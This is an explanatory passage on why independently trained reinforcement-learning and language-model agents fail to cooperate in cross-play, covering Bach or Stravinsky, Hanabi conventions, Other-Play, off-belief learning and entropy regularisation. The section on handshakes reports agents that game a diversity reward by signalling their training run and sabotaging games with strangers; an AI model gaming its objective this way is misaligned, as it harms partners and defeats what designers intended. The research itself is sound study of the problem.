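# Why independently trained agents that cooperate in self-play fail to cooperate with each other in mixed-motive games

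## Self-play, cross-play and mixed-motive games

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. Researchers usually train a group of agents together and then test the same group. With many learning methods, the agents in this test find a way to cooperate and keep to it, even in mixed-motive games, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. A second group trained the same way from scratch usually cooperates too, but an agent from the first group often fails to cooperate with one from the second.

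In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues ran LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) 40 times on the same two-player game. In this algorithm, each learner accounts for how its own updates will change what the other learns. Agents from the same run earned 2.69 and 1.34 per round on average. When LOLA agents from different runs played the same game in 40 random pairs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70.

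A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action available to an agent, based on its history of observations. A training run is one complete execution of a learning algorithm, and it produces one policy for each player in the game. Researchers call runs "seeds" when they differ only in their random numbers. The self-play score of a run is the payoff when its own policies play each other. The cross-play score is the payoff when policies from separate runs or algorithms play each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the cross-play test in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In the standard version of the test, neither policy learns any further.

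### Three kinds of game

Whether cooperation survives cross-play depends heavily on the game, and two concepts from game theory help classify games. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium (or just "equilibrium") if neither player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own policy. A pair is Pareto-optimal if no other pair gives one player more without giving the other less. An equilibrium can be bad for both players, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell of the payoff table, the row player's payoff comes first.

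| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns more by defecting whether the column player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer the (3, 3) they get from mutual cooperation. A game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. Cooperation is difficult here because the players are tempted to defect, not because they are unsure what cooperating would mean.

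A pure coordination game has the opposite character.

| Pure coordination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the players have identical payoffs and need only choose compatible actions. Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, and neither player prefers one to the other. Players who haven't trained together can still fail to coordinate. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together can settle on a lever and earn the point every time. Two players with no shared history and no way to tell the levers apart will match one time in ten.

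The game in the LOLA experiment was a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

| Bach or Stravinsky | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are again Pareto-optimal equilibria, but the row player prefers B and the column player prefers S. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. A player who departs from an agreed B or S gets 0, so neither is tempted to cheat, but the players lack an agreement about which outcome to aim for.

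The unequal payoffs make agreement harder to reach. If the two outcomes paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players could toss a coin they can both see, earn 2.5 each on average, and have little reason to disagree. With (4, 1) for B and (2, 2) for S, B gives the larger total but S gives the worse-off player more, so two reasonable welfare functions (rules for scoring outcomes) lead to different actions.

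Stastny and colleagues ran LOLA on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma in which players are tempted to defect, and on Bach or Stravinsky, a bargaining problem in which they disagree about which outcome to coordinate on. Every pair of agents from different runs cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cross-play lowered payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky. The two categories can overlap, and the researchers also built a grid game that is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem.

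### Repetition and the folk theorem

In most of these experiments the agents play a repeated game, in which the same players play the same stage game many times and can react to earlier rounds. A discount factor sets how much future payoffs count. In the LOLA experiments it was 0.96, so a payoff in the next round was worth 96% of the same payoff now.

Repetition makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever, a player who defects first gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). At a discount factor of 0.96, the later losses add up to 48, which is more than the gain of 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

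The same threat can support many other arrangements. By the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, any average payoffs that the stage game can produce, and that give each player more than it could secure on its own, are the payoffs of some equilibrium of the repeated game. The players follow an agreed pattern, and each punishes the other for leaving it. The theorem does not determine which pattern they will follow.

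Strictly speaking, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also has rival cooperative equilibria. One player might defect in every fifth round while the other tolerates it, for average payoffs of 3.4 and 2.4. Both still do better than under mutual defection, and no other arrangement is better for both. But unlike Bach or Stravinsky, the game is the same for both players and has one obvious symmetric solution, which separate training runs tend to find.

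Bach or Stravinsky with unequal payoffs has no such answer. By randomising suitably between B and S, the row player can secure an average of 4/3 whatever the other does, and the column player can secure 2/3. Both players get more than this if they always play B, always play S, or alternate between the two in any way, so all of these can be equilibria. In the working draft, LOLA reached several of them in self-play. The policies could react only to the last pair of actions, so the results clustered near three pairs of average payoffs: (4, 1) for always B, (2, 2) for always S, and (3, 1.5) for alternation. In cross-play, the players averaged 1.30 and 0.70, almost exactly what they could have secured without any cooperation. The draft suggests that the policies resemble tit-for-tat, so that each agent treats the other's pattern as a deviation and punishes it.

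### The cross-play matrix

To measure the failure, researchers arrange the scores in a cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the payoff when the policy from run i takes the first seat and the policy from run j takes the second. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the remaining cells hold the cross-play scores. Let D be the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of everything off it. The proportional loss is

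(D − O) / D,

the share of the average self-play payoff that goes missing when the partners come from different runs. The formula comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to measure what they call joint policy correlation; in one of their games D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%.

In this example, three training runs on Bach or Stravinsky, with the payoffs above, produce three simple policies. In run 1, both agents always play B. In run 2, both always play S. In run 3, both play B in odd rounds and S in even rounds, whatever the partner does. Each cell gives the sum of the two players' payoffs, averaged over rounds.

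| First seat \ second seat | Run 1 (always B) | Run 2 (always S) | Run 3 (alternates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (always B)** | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Run 2 (always S)** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Run 3 (alternates)** | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

In self-play, run 1 earns 4 + 1 = 5 in every round and run 2 earns 2 + 2 = 4. Run 3 alternates between 5 and 4, averaging 4.5. Agents from runs 1 and 2 never match, so they earn 0 together. Agents from runs 1 and 3 match only in odd rounds, so they average 5 / 2 = 2.5. Agents from runs 2 and 3 match only in even rounds, so they average 4 / 2 = 2. The diagonal mean is therefore D = (5 + 4 + 4.5) / 3 = 4.5. Each off-diagonal value occurs twice, so the off-diagonal mean is O = (0 + 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 1.5. The loss is (4.5 − 1.5) / 4.5, or 67%. All three runs reach a Pareto-optimal outcome in self-play, so anyone who looked only at the diagonal would count all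 three as successes.

The 67% would be the same if both matching outcomes paid (1, 1), because the payoffs cancel and the figure depends only on the share of rounds in which the actions match. A proportional loss therefore measures the size of a failure but not its cause, which could be a conflict over who gets more or a choice between outcomes the agents value equally.

Suppose a fourth run alternates as run 3 does but starts with S. It also earns 4.5 in self-play, but it earns 0 when paired with run 3, because one agent plays B whenever the other plays S. Runs 3 and 4 divide the gains in the same way, yet they fail together as completely as runs 1 and 2, which divide them differently.

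### What the averages leave out

The mean of 1.5 in the worked example matches none of the pairs' scores, which are 0, 2 and 2.5. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, observe that real cross-play scores also tend to cluster around several separate values, so a study with few seeds may miss some of them. A single bad run also affects the mean more than it might seem to, because its scores fill a whole row and a whole column of the matrix. Hu and colleagues therefore reported their averages with and without the worst model. For one training method in the card game Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, leaving out one of twelve models raised the cross-play mean from 17.65 to 21.09.

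Scoring each pair separately avoids some of this. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides the sum of a pair's two cross-play payoffs, one for each seating, by the sum of its two self-play payoffs. In the worked example, this gives 0 for runs 1 and 2, 0.53 for runs 1 and 3, and 0.47 for runs 2 and 3. The ratio is undefined when both runs earn nothing in self-play. The paper sets it to 1 in that case, on the ground that the two agents are alike in having failed, so a high score can mean that both agents failed.

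Swapping two agents' positions can matter as much as changing partners. In their grid game, Stastny and colleagues paired an agent trained for the highest total payoff with an agent trained for a more equal split. On a scale where 1 is the best score, the pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 with the positions swapped. The average, 0.52, is far from both. A total can also hide how much each player gains or loses, so Lanctot and colleagues recommend a separate loss for each player in games where the two positions differ. In the three-run example both players happen to lose 67%, while in the LOLA experiment the row player lost 52% and the column player 48%.

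Comparing losses between games is riskier still, since the figure depends on the payoff for failure. If every run cooperated with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and every mixed pair defected, D would be 6 and O would be 2, so a total collapse of cooperation would be a loss of 67%. In Bach or Stravinsky, a total collapse is a loss of 100%. With negative payoffs, the formula gives the wrong sign. The working draft has a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, where the same collapse would count as a gain of 100%. In their later paper, Stastny and colleagues subtract the score of failed cooperation before they divide, which removes the problem as long as everyone agrees on what counts as failure.

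### Seeds, implementations and algorithms

Cross-play between agents trained with different random seeds is the mildest version of the test, because the agents share an algorithm, a network design and a reward. Hu and colleagues defend it as an easy substitute for testing with unfamiliar partners. They argue that if agents from separate runs of one method can't work with each other, they are unlikely to work with agents from another process, let alone with people. Success between seeds is much weaker evidence that agents will work with unfamiliar partners, since they may be relying on a shared habit that agents trained differently lack.

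Two teams may also write their own code for the same method, a case that falls between changing only the random seed and changing the algorithm. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by varying details such as the learning-rate schedule and the network's initial weights. They kept eleven versions and trained eight seeds of each. Pairs from the same version scored 4.89 on average and pairs from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports studies that vary only the seed, but it comes from one game with fully shared payoffs and one method, Other-Play, which is designed to make separate runs compatible. It may not hold in a bargaining problem.

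Agents trained with different algorithms may differ not only through chance and code but also in what they have learned to pursue, and one of them may not cooperate with anybody. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four language models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs in the table above. When they asked for an action without any reasoning, the three larger models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected in almost every round. In mixed pairs, the larger models still cooperated fully with each other, but every pair that included Llama-3-8B fell into mutual defection.

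Rounding each pair's total to 6 (full cooperation) or 2 (full defection) gives a matrix with D = 5 and O = 4, a proportional loss of 20%. The loss is zero without Llama-3-8B, which defects in self-play as well as in cross-play. Cross-play failure is puzzling only when both agents cooperate with their own training partners but fail to cooperate with each other.

Careful researchers therefore check self-play scores first. Wolski and colleagues began with 22 versions and discarded the 11 whose self-play scores were too low. This filter needs more care in a bargaining problem, where a run can have a lower total score because its agents share more equally. In the worked example, a threshold just above 4 would discard run 2, even though its agents cooperate well, and would reduce the measured loss from 67% to 47%.

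## The view that agents settle on arbitrary conventions: evidence from Hanabi

In the lever game, two agents with identical interests fail because they have learned to pull different levers, and nothing in the game marks one lever as the right one. On one view, most cross-play failures have this cause. A game has a symmetry if swapping some of its labels, such as the names of the levers or the colours of a set of cards, leaves every payoff unchanged. When a good strategy has to treat those labels differently, it has several equally good versions, and a training run reaches one of them by chance. Agents from the same run share that version, so their self-play results don't show that others exist.

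The main evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Researchers use it to study zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must cooperate the first time they play together. The agents' designers may agree on a general training method beforehand, but not on a strategy. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses "zero-shot coordination" only for partners trained with the same algorithm, while its term "ad-hoc teamplay" includes humans and agents trained in other ways.

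### How a hint acquires a private meaning

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they play correctly, so the maximum score is 25. Some shuffles make 25 impossible, so even perfect players would average slightly less than 25.

Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and under the usual scoring a team that loses all three gets zero.

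Because tokens are scarce, players gain by making a hint convey more than the fact it states. Suppose that early in training, an agent happens to hint red slightly more often when its partner's first card is playable. The partner learns to play its first card after a red hint, because doing so earns points. This makes the red hint more useful in those situations, so the first agent gives it more often. Eventually "red" means "play your first card", even if that card is green. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) attribute self-play conventions to agents adapting to each other's random biases in this way. They call what a hint states outright "grounded" information, as opposed to what a listener can infer only by knowing the convention.

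In another run, red may come to mean "play your third card". A code that matches five colours to five card positions has 120 versions (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), all equally good. If two agents from separate runs each learn a version at random, they will agree on the meaning of a given colour one time in five. When they disagree, the listener may play a card that doesn't fit and lose a life.

### Scores between separately trained agents in 2020

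In 2020, Hu and colleagues measured the effect, starting with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi in self-play. They trained twelve SAD agents, three seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. They repeated this with three variants of SAD. The first adds an auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable. The second adds Other-Play, the researchers' own method, and the third adds both.

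| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The four methods score almost the same in self-play, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. The agents differed in network design as well as seed, so the averages don't isolate the effect of chance. But network design can't be the whole explanation, because each SAD agent failed with every other SAD agent, including those with the same design.

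To see what the agents had learned, the researchers plotted how often each action followed each of the partner's actions over 1,000 self-play games. They did this for the agent with the best cross-play score under each method and for that agent's worst partner. The plots for the two SAD agents look very different. One agent uses a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other takes it to mean "play your second card". The plots average over everything else in the game, such as which cards are already on the table, so they give only a rough picture of a convention, but they show directly that two successful runs gave the same signal different meanings.

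The failure doesn't depend on deep neural networks. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, used CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation that plays against itself repeatedly and shifts towards the actions that would have done better in hindsight. CFR+ is deterministic, so they randomised its starting strategy. They compared the strategies from 30 runs by vulnerability, which is how far a player's payoff can fall below its self-play level when the other players come from different runs.

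Vulnerability was low in a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small poker game. The researchers showed that the learned strategies stay in a part of the game that behaves almost like a set of separate two-player contests with fixed total payoffs, where a strategy learned in self-play is safe against strangers. In a toy version of Hanabi, this approximation was much worse, and they describe the self-play strategies as highly vulnerable. Vulnerability measures the worst pairing rather than the average, so it can't be compared with the losses in the table, but the contrast suggests that the structure of the game matters more than the type of learner.

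### Other-Play

If runs fail together because they break symmetries differently, training that makes symmetry-breaking useless should repair the failure. Other-Play applies this idea. Ordinary self-play looks for the two policies that score highest together:

maximise J(π₁, π₂),

where J is the expected score when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Other-Play instead looks for policies that

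maximise the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed accordingly. In Hanabi, training works as follows:

1. The researchers specify the symmetries, which are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours.
2. Before each practice game, the program draws a random rearrangement for each agent. An agent whose rearrangement swaps red and blue sees every red card as blue, and when it chooses to hint blue, the game carries out a hint of red.
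3. The agents play the game and receive the ordinary score.
4. The learning algorithm updates their policies in the usual way.

Conventions that depend on colour labels, such as "red means play your first card", do no better than chance here, because the speaker's red reaches the listener as a random colour. Hints about rank still work, and so do colour hints that only tell the partner which cards share a colour.

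Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score, so relabelling one of them has the same effect as relabelling each independently. The Other-Play objective is therefore the average score of two agents that have learned the same strategy but broken its symmetries at random. This is the cross-play score that the arbitrary-convention view predicts, and Other-Play trains agents to raise it.

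Other-Play can require agents to give up some of their self-play score. Hu and colleagues changed the lever game so that one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine give 1. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partners, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random score 1/9 on average. Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever, the only one the rules distinguish, and scored 0.9 with both training partners and strangers.

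In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score of plain SAD from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play hardly changed. This is the best evidence in the 2020 results that agents settle on arbitrary conventions, because the method changes only the labels. Random relabelling also gives agents more varied practice, which could have helped by itself. But Hu and colleagues also varied the partners by training a population of agents together, and this didn't produce high cross-play scores.

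Other-Play also improved scores with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. If a team lost all three lives, the points it had already scored still counted.

The auxiliary task's effect is harder to explain by symmetry alone. The task raised the cross-play score to 17.65, more than Other-Play did, without any relabelling. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on grounded information. Other-Play also left some private conventions in place. In the plots for SAD with Other-Play, the worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling can't disrupt this rule because it treats all colours alike, but the rule is as arbitrary as a code based on red.

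### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, directly targets arbitrary conventions and needs no list of symmetries. An agent in a cooperative game has to interpret its partner's past actions and predict its future ones. Off-belief learning separates these tasks. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but plans for a future in which everyone follows π₁, the new policy it is learning. If π₀ acts at random, a hint reveals only the fact it states, because a random player does not choose hints to convey anything more.

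The researchers illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5. In self-play, the agents in each run learn either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog", and either rule earns 10. Across ten runs, cross-play pairs earned 10 when their rules matched and lost 10 when they didn't.

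Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so he expects a guess to earn 0 on average and declines, which earns 0.5. Alice plans for this response. She expects 0.5 from signalling, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the wall, since Bob will use what he sees. All ten runs learned to remove the wall. If Alice planned for a partner who also acts at random in the future, she would expect removing the wall to lose almost 5 points on average and would end the game instead.

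In Hanabi, the agent can't calculate what random play would imply about its hidden cards, so a second network learns to estimate it. During training, the program draws a plausible hand from this estimate, simulates the partner's reply to the agent's action, and updates the policy on the simulated result. The process then repeats with the trained policy as the new π₀. The resulting level-2 agent assumes that its partner gives useful facts rather than random ones, and conventions return in a predictable order. A given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in action choice provably lead to a unique π₁.

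The researchers trained ten runs per method. In three-player games, each cross-play team combined agents from three different runs. The researchers also tested the agents with Clone Bot, a network that imitates human players.

| Method, three players | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
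| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Other-Play lost 28% of its self-play score, while level-4 off-belief learning lost less than 2%. The Other-Play agents had already trained with random colours, so different colour codes can't explain their loss. The two-player results suggest that the agents differ in which kind of hint they use to tell a partner to play a card. Most Other-Play agents use rank hints, but one of the twelve runs in the 2020 study used colour hints. No symmetry of Hanabi turns ranks into colours, so Other-Play can't prevent this split. Other-Play agents scored 4.05 on average when Hu and colleagues paired them with a partner that had been rewarded for colour hints early in training.

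These results support a broader version of the view than the one about symmetries. Runs can diverge whenever several options work equally well once both partners adopt the same one, even if relabelling doesn't turn one option into another. Agents also scored lower without conventions, with two-player agents at level 1, which use only grounded information, scoring 20.92 in self-play, compared with 24.10 at level 4.

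The proof that off-belief learning has a unique result assumes that players move one at a time. In a one-round game with simultaneous moves, such as the lever game, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play. Designers can impose an order in which the second player doesn't see the first player's move, but the result may depend on the order they choose.

### Entropy and the current scores

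Later work has beaten both sets of scores. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, nearly closed the gap between seeds by changing one setting of a standard algorithm, independent PPO. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of an agent's choices, so that agents keep exploring. The researchers raised the coefficient on this bonus well above its usual level during training, then made each agent always choose its most probable action during testing.

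| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low entropy coefficient is 0.01, and the high one is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. The best earlier cross-play score for two players was 24.30. Each average comes from only four or five seeds, but the averages for low and high entropy differ by far more than the reported errors.

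A private code starts as a small accidental bias that both agents reinforce. The entropy bonus pushes their choices towards randomness, and a strong enough bonus stops the bias from growing. Forkel and colleagues prove that when the bonus is above some threshold, learning reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every situation and follows the exact direction of improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also claimed a proof for learning in finite, noisy steps, but they found an error and now offer that part as a conjecture.

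A large entropy bonus doesn't work in every game. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the wall costs 8 points, the best symmetric strategy is still to remove it, which earns 2 points, while ending the game earns 1. But if Bob always guesses, removing the wall is better for Alice only if he is right more than 95% of the time. A bonus large enough to prevent private signals also makes Bob guess wrong too often, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, the game in which Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play, the gap closed only when entropy was so high that agents could barely learn to play.

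The Hanabi results fit the arbitrary-convention view well, but they don't rule out overfitting to the training partner. An agent whose partner acts more randomly also encounters more situations, which could help it cooperate with new partners even if no convention is involved.

### Conventions among language models

Language models bring conventions from their training data. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had models play the cat-and-dog game with the original 5-point cost. They explained cross-play to the models and told them to aim for a high score in it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, which worked with copies of itself. In one failed game, it stated that no rule was better than another, then chose this one as the usual one. Its partner, GPT-5.2, treated "light on" as the natural signal for a dog.

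Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, which is the best choice without an agreed signal. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 remove it more often.

Labels can also help these agents. In one small game where models wrote their strategies as computer code, separately written programs nearly always agreed because they matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. Other-Play would discard this information. But alphabetical order is fragile because translating the labels can change it. In German, for example, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

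Hayler and colleagues then instructed all the models, in a short text, to avoid any signal they could replace with an equally good one. With this instruction, models that chose their moves directly consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It did little for models that wrote code. In games where partners could have developed a convention as they played, it made the models too cautious to try.

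In a reduced form of Hanabi, the same researchers traced most failures to mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the receiver of a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, while the giver did not. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that in full Hanabi, teams of one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3. Their scores did not collapse as the SAD agents' did, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Both averages are well below the roughly 20 points that off-belief agents score without any conventions, so these models may have had few private conventions that could conflict.

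### Handshakes and mixed-play

Training an agent with partners that use many different conventions can prepare it for unfamiliar partners. A designer can build such a set of partners by rewarding each new pair of agents for scoring well together and badly with the pairs already in the set. A low cross-play score should mean that the new pair has found a different strategy. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents can earn this reward without finding a different strategy. The agents learn a handshake, an action that reveals whether the partner comes from the same run, and sabotage the game if it does not.

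An example comes from Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver meals. One player puts a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and the two then cook normally, but a partner from a different run keeps fetching onions. When the first player sees that the plate hasn't moved, it stops cooperating, even if the new partner's way of cooking would have suited it.

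Mixed-play makes the handshake unreliable. Each practice game begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play. The game then switches without notice, at a random moment, to pure self-play, where agents earn the normal reward for scoring well. An agent that sees an untouched plate may therefore be in a game that rewards cooperation, so sabotage after a failed handshake loses it points. In a study with human players, an agent trained on the resulting set of conventions outscored agents trained by self-play alone.

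Handshakes of this kind arise because the training explicitly rewards low cross-play scores. Ordinary self-play in Hanabi doesn't, so handshakes don't explain the SAD results. But self-play in a repeated mixed-motive game can reward a similar behavior, punishing strangers, because it protects an agent from exploitation. The LOLA agents may have learned to do this.

### What a shared payoff leaves out

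In all these cooperative games, the players receive the same payoff, so no player has a reason to prefer one convention over another. If every Hanabi agent adopted the colour code of a single run, no player would lose anything, and an agent that could identify its partner's code would benefit from following it. In Bach or Stravinsky, however, the column player prefers S, so it might keep playing S even if it correctly predicts that its partner will always play B. Swapping B and S also changes the payoffs, so it is not the kind of symmetry that Other-Play requires.

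Mixed-motive games contain some choices that matter little to either player, such as who goes first when two players take turns. Agents that agree on how to divide the gains can still fail to coordinate on such a choice, as two Hanabi agents with different colour codes do.

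## Turn-taking, territory and alliances as conventions in mixed-motive games

When the two coordinated outcomes in Bach or Stravinsky have payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players can share the gains equally by taking turns. They must still settle whose favourite comes first, and separate training runs can settle this differently. The arbitrary-convention view therefore also applies to games with conflicting interests when players agree on how to share the gains but not on details such as timing, place or role.

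### How alternation breaks

Each player slightly prefers to go first. At the discount factor of 0.96 used in the LOLA experiments, the player whose favourite comes first earns about 0.5 more in total than the other, out of roughly 62.5 each. But if they fail to coordinate in the first round, one player loses 3 points and the other loses 2, so either would do better to go second than to lose even one round to a disagreement about the order.

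The simplest way to alternate is to count rounds and ignore the partner. The table shows how an agent that plays B, S, B, S fares with three partners that also count rounds.

| Partner's pattern | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Matching rounds | Average payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSBS | B | S | B | S | 4 of 4 | 2.5 |
| SBSB | S | B | S | B | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| BBSS | B | B | S | S | 2 of 4 | 1.25 |

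Two agents that both alternate but start on opposite actions never match, as in the earlier example. An agent playing BSBS and one playing BBSS match half the time, even if BBSS starts a round earlier or later. Each player could secure an average of 1.2 per round by randomising, whatever the other did, so the pair that never matches would do better by randomising, and the pair that matches half the time gains almost nothing from its cooperative habits.

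If agents learn to start with B in half of a large number of runs and with S in the other half, two randomly paired agents each earn either 2.5 or 0. The average is 1.25, a proportional loss of 50%.

A rule that reacts to the partner can correct a phase mismatch. Suppose an agent always plays the opposite of its partner's last action. If a clock-driven partner starts on the other action, the two fail to match in round 1 but match in every later round. But two agents that both use this rule can get stuck. If one plays B and the other S, each repeats its own action forever, because that action is the opposite of what its partner just played. In self-play, two such agents that start on the same action alternate perfectly, so the fault may never appear in training.

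Agents can break the deadlock if both switch actions after a match and choose independently at random after a mismatch. Each round after a mismatch then has an even chance of producing a match, so they lose one more round on average after the first failure. A fixed rule such as "after a mismatch, play B" works faster when both agents follow it, but it is another convention. If one agent follows that rule and its partner comes from a run that learned "after a mismatch, play S", they will mismatch indefinitely. An agent that punishes every departure from its own pattern, as the LOLA agents seem to do, can also prevent recovery, because it may never return to cooperation after a mismatch.

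### Taking turns at a shared chore

Turn-taking can also divide work. In the game Cleanup, described in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), players earn a point for each apple they pick in an orchard beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river and slows apple growth, stopping it altogether above a certain level. A player can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean. Everyone needs a clean river, but each player would rather pick apples while somebody else cleans.

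*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) recounts a 2018 experiment by Hughes and colleagues, which confirmed that learning agents face this dilemma. The researchers prevented some agents from cleaning and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. A player earned more when everyone cooperated than when everyone defected, but when the other four players all cooperated, it earned even more by defecting.

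McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, found that people cooperated effectively in this game when they could identify one another and track reputations, but not when anonymous. Learning agents with a built-in concern for reputation showed the same difference. This concern helped them develop a turn-taking strategy in which no player kept to a fixed territory.

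These findings concern cooperation within groups, so we can only infer that turn-takers from separate runs would clash. In a two-player version, one run might teach the first player to clean in odd periods and the second in even periods, while another run teaches the reverse. If the first player from one run met the second player from the other, both would clean in odd periods and neither would clean in even ones. Because pollution builds up gradually, the orchard might survive these gaps, so the loss could be smaller than in Bach or Stravinsky. Agents that watch who has cleaned recently, instead of counting periods, might avoid the clash altogether.

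### Territory

Players can also divide a resource by place. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a grid world where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. A picked apple has a 10% chance per step of returning if there are more than four apples within two squares, but if there are none, it doesn't return until the game restarts. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the apples run out. Agents can also "tag" one another with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

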